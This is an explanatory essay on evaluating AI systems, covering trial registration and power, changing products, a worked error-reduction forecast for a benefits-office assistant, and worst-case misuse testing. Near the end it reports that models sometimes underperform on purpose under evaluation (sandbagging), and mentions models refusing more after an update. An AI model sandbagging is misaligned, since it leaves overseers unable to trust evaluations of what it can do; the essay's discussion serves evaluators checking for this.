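Researchers should register the main outcome, the comparison and the rules for excluding people before they see any data. Hong and colleagues registered completion of the three central tasks as their main outcome, and 5.2 percent of the AI group achieved it, against 6.6 percent of the comparison group. They also found higher success with AI in four of the five individual tasks. Without the registration, readers couldn't tell whether the researchers had picked whichever result suited them. A fixed plan is hard to follow if the model changes partway through the study, so researchers should specify in advance what they will do in that case. Registration also doesn't guarantee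 publication. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, the researchers expected three never to be published, because of security or commercial secrecy.

The trial has to be large enough to detect the effect that matters. Those 16 studies had a median of 110 participants. With 110 people in two equal groups, a trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least

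2.8 × 2 / √110 = 0.53

standard deviations. That is more than the average effect of human tutoring.

*Principles and Guidelines* advises planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 when a field has no better figures, and using a stricter threshold than usual (p < 0.005) for new claims. Detecting an effect of 0.35 at that threshold takes about 430 people. But tutoring does have better figures, and programs with thousands of students typically had effects below 0.20. Detecting an effect of 0.10 would take about 5,300 people, or roughly half that if earlier scores explained half of the variation. The stricter threshold prevents false alarms, but in small trials any result large enough to pass it will probably be exaggerated.

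Precise estimates are much easier to get from benchmarks than from tutoring trials, because benchmarks don't require recruiting participants. NIST has published statistical methods for estimating the uncertainty in benchmark scores and demonstrated them on 22 models, so evaluators have little reason to omit uncertainty estimates.

### Testing a product that keeps changing

An AI model can change during a trial. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed noticed that the same model refused far more requests after an update. Another observed that repeating a human study with a newer model would mean recruiting new participants.

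Alicea and McCormick (2026), in *AI is rapidly changing education and research needs to keep up*, want evidence gathered in stages. Early on, developers would run quick A/B tests, which randomly give users one of two versions of a tool. The education organization Teaching Lab, for example, is comparing a standard AI coach for teachers with one that emphasizes student-centered lessons. Researchers can see within weeks whether the teachers' coaching sessions differ. Large trials would follow once the tool is stable and has changed what teachers do. J-PAL's *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* similarly asks funders not to demand impact trials too early.

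The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) sets out four steps in which developers check whether the system works as intended, whether people keep using it, whether it changes what they think and do, and whether their lives improve. The first step can be as small as having experts review replies to 30 to 50 typical requests.

A/B tests alone are weak evidence because both versions may be useless. The Taipei trial had a similar limit, since everyone in it had the chatbot. Quick measures can also mislead. In the Turkish trial, unrestricted GPT-4 raised practice scores but lowered exam scores.

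IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* proposes instead that researchers first run an impact trial, once the product works, to set a baseline. A/B tests then guide later changes, and researchers run a new trial when the product, its users or the world has changed enough. This seems better for a product that many people already use, because its owners would otherwise keep improving something that may never have worked. J-PAL's advice is more sensible for an early prototype.

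In either case, an efficacy trial should come before an effectiveness trial. A tool that can't help under favourable conditions will rarely help under ordinary ones, so a failure in the cheaper efficacy trial can save the cost of the larger one. A useful intermediate step from medicine is the silent "shadow" trial, in which the system works on real cases but its advice doesn't affect anyone's care. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) mentions using these trials before staged releases.

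Researchers can handle updates by freezing one version for the whole trial. Or they can treat the updates as part of the product, record when each one arrived and give it to everyone at the same time. The result then applies to a changing service, which may be what the customer is buying.

Companies could also run cheaper trials by using rollouts they already plan. If a firm can't give a new assistant to everyone at once, it can randomly choose who gets it first and compare the early and late groups. One of Paskov's interviewees considered this an underused opportunity. But the comparison ends when the last group gets access, so a quick rollout leaves no time for a delayed test.

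An old trial also remains partly useful, because a stronger model's better explanations won't by themselves make students ask for help. An evaluator could reasonably reuse the trial's figures on how often people sought help and retest only the quality of the answers.

### A forecast for an invented assistant

Suppose a state benefits office decides 10,000 applications a month and gets 10 percent of them wrong. A company offers an assistant that found 90 percent of the errors in a benchmark of sample applications. The office wants to know how many errors the assistant would prevent.

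The answer depends on a series of events that must all happen. The office first tries the assistant on its own old files, which are messier than the benchmark's, and the assistant finds 80 percent of the known errors. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) recommends this kind of check, in which evaluators identify the differences between the benchmark and the real setting and measure how much each one lowers performance. The other figures are the office's guesses, based on how staff use its existing software.

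| Link in the chain | Best guess | Plausible range | Where a better figure would come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| The caseworker has working access | 90% | Known | Computer records |
| She opens the assistant for the case | 40% | 20–60% | Usage records from a pilot |
| She gives it the complete file | 70% | 50–90% | A review of sample sessions |
| It finds the error | 80% | 70–90% | More old files with known errors |
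| She corrects a mistake that would otherwise have stood | 50% | 30–70% | A trial with independent auditors |

The share of errors that the assistant would prevent is

0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.10

or 10 in every 100. If every guess turned out at the bottom of its range, the figure would be 2, and if every guess turned out at the top, it would be 31. Neither is likely. If each value could fall anywhere in its range with equal chance, independently of the others, about 90 percent of the combinations would give between 4 and 18. The true range is probably wider, because caseworkers who like the assistant may both open it more and follow its advice more.

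The assistant will also cause some errors. Without it, staff would decide 900 of 1,000 applications correctly and 100 incorrectly. They would open the assistant for 36 percent of the 900, or 324. If it wrongly objected to 5 percent of those, it would give about 16 false warnings, and if staff followed one in eight, they would make 2 new errors. Overall, the office should expect about 8 fewer errors than the original 100, with a range of roughly 2 to 16 fewer.

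By the same calculation, running the software automatically on every application could help more than improving the model. A model that found 90 percent of the errors would prevent 11 in every 100 instead of 10. Automatic checks could prevent 25 if staff took the extra warnings as seriously as the ones they had asked for. They might not, given that when Khan Academy made its tutor open by itself, students wrote to it no more often.

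A pilot would be worth running before any large trial. If it showed that staff opened the assistant for 35 to 45 percent of cases, the range for errors prevented would narrow from 4–18 to about 6–15. Confirming that the error rate fell would take much more work. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 10 to 9.2 percent, auditors would have to check about 21,000 decisions in each of the two groups, and more if some caseworkers are much more careful than others. At half an hour per decision, checking both groups would take about 21,000 hours. The office might sensibly settle for the pilot if the assistant is cheap, and insist on the trial if it is expensive or if a wrong decision could leave a family without money.

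### Why there is no standard discount

No single factor converts benchmark scores into forecasts. In the example, a score of 90 percent became a reduction in errors of about 8 percent. That ratio of about eleven to one came almost entirely from how that office would use that assistant, so it may not hold for the next product. If the system had run automatically and corrected errors by itself, the same score would have meant a much larger reduction in errors.

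The discount a test result needs varies just as much in real cases. Maintainers would have accepted about half of the AI-written code that passed its tests, while a formal proof that passes a reliable checker can be counted as valid with no discount. Even within tutoring, the choice of test changed the measured gains a lot for software but only a little for human tutors.

Benchmarks and trials also use different units. A benchmark score is usually the share of tasks done correctly, while a trial may report standard deviations, hours or lives. Evaluators can't multiply "90 percent correct" by some factor to get an effect size without some account of what people do with the correct answers. They also can't add up a separate penalty for each flaw in a study, because the flaws tend to occur together, and some benchmark scores are already too low before any penalty.

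A narrower adjustment can be reasonable. If five similar assistants have done well in trials at similar offices, a sixth will probably do about as well, and an office considering it should base its initial estimate on their results. Few fields have that many trials yet. It would help to have a shared database of which assumptions earlier trials have tested, as *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* suggests.

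### When evaluators need to know the most a system can do

A school wants to know how much its average student will gain. The average gain is less useful for deciding whether a model could help a terrorist, because a few capable people can do most of the harm. Seven of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed dealt at least partly with worst-case misuse.

Suppose a system raises the chance of success at a dangerous task from 10 to 60 percent for the most skilled 2 percent of users and does nothing for anyone else. The average rises by only

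0.02 × 50 = 1 percentage point

A trial the size of Hong's would have one or two such people in its AI group and would almost certainly find no effect. It would be a serious mistake here to lower the estimate of the system's ability to account for ordinary use, although a school should do so.

Tests with ordinary users can understate what a model is able to do. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts on three of the four question sets that experts had answered. Yet the models often did better still on their own, so the novices were not getting the best out of them. The study had only 57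 participants, but this gap is a good reason to test models alone as well as with users.

Users also improve. One interviewee complained that studies confuse how well people use AI today with how well they would use the same model after a few years of practice. A safety evaluator deciding on a release needs to know how well experienced users would do with the model, which a trial with beginners doesn't measure.

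Treating the best score as a forecast of harm is the opposite error. Hong's participants had strong models too, but they had to work with their hands, and few in either group finished. That doesn't prove the models were harmless, because only nine people completed the central tasks, four with AI and five without. The 95 percent interval for the AI group's success rate therefore runs from about a quarter of the comparison group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. In an exploratory analysis of all the tasks, AI made success on a typical one an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they stopped. Mid-2025 models probably didn't make novices dramatically better at this work, but newer models may do more.

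Safety evaluators therefore need both kinds of test. Experts should try to get the most from the system, with good tools and plenty of attempts, and trials with people should show which practical obstacles remain. Even the expert test may underestimate what the system can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that models in experiments have sometimes performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. A low score is reassuring only if the evaluators have checked the records for sandbagging, broken tools and mistaken refusals.

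### Matching the evaluation to the decision

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says automated benchmarks can't meet every objective, but recommends them when time, expertise or money is short. That is fair, as long as a benchmark can inform the decision being made.

| Decision | Most suitable evaluation | Result to look at |
|---|---|---|
| Which model to build a product on | A benchmark of the developer's own tasks, with hidden questions | Accuracy with its uncertainty, and the records of failures |
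| Whether to change a feature | An A/B test | The behaviour it should change, plus a check for harm |
| Whether a product can help at all | An efficacy trial | An unaided test, if the claim is about learning |
| Whether to buy it for a school or company | An effectiveness trial against current tools | The average for everyone offered it, and the cost |
| Whether a powerful model is safe to release | Expert attempts to get the most from it, plus trials with people | The best performance and the upper end of the interval |
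| Whether to accept a formal proof | A proof checker and a review of the statement | Whether the proof passes and proves the right thing |

Often nobody has run the trial that a school or company needs. A developer has little to gain from a careful comparison with a free chatbot, and one school can't recruit enough students to detect a small effect. Paskov and colleagues argue that governments and charities should fund shared tasks and studies that cover several models, since no single organization has a strong incentive to fund them. Only one of their 16 interviewees worked at an AI company, so the companies might describe the obstacles differently. The companies also have the usage records and control the rollouts, so an outside evaluator can do much better work with their help.
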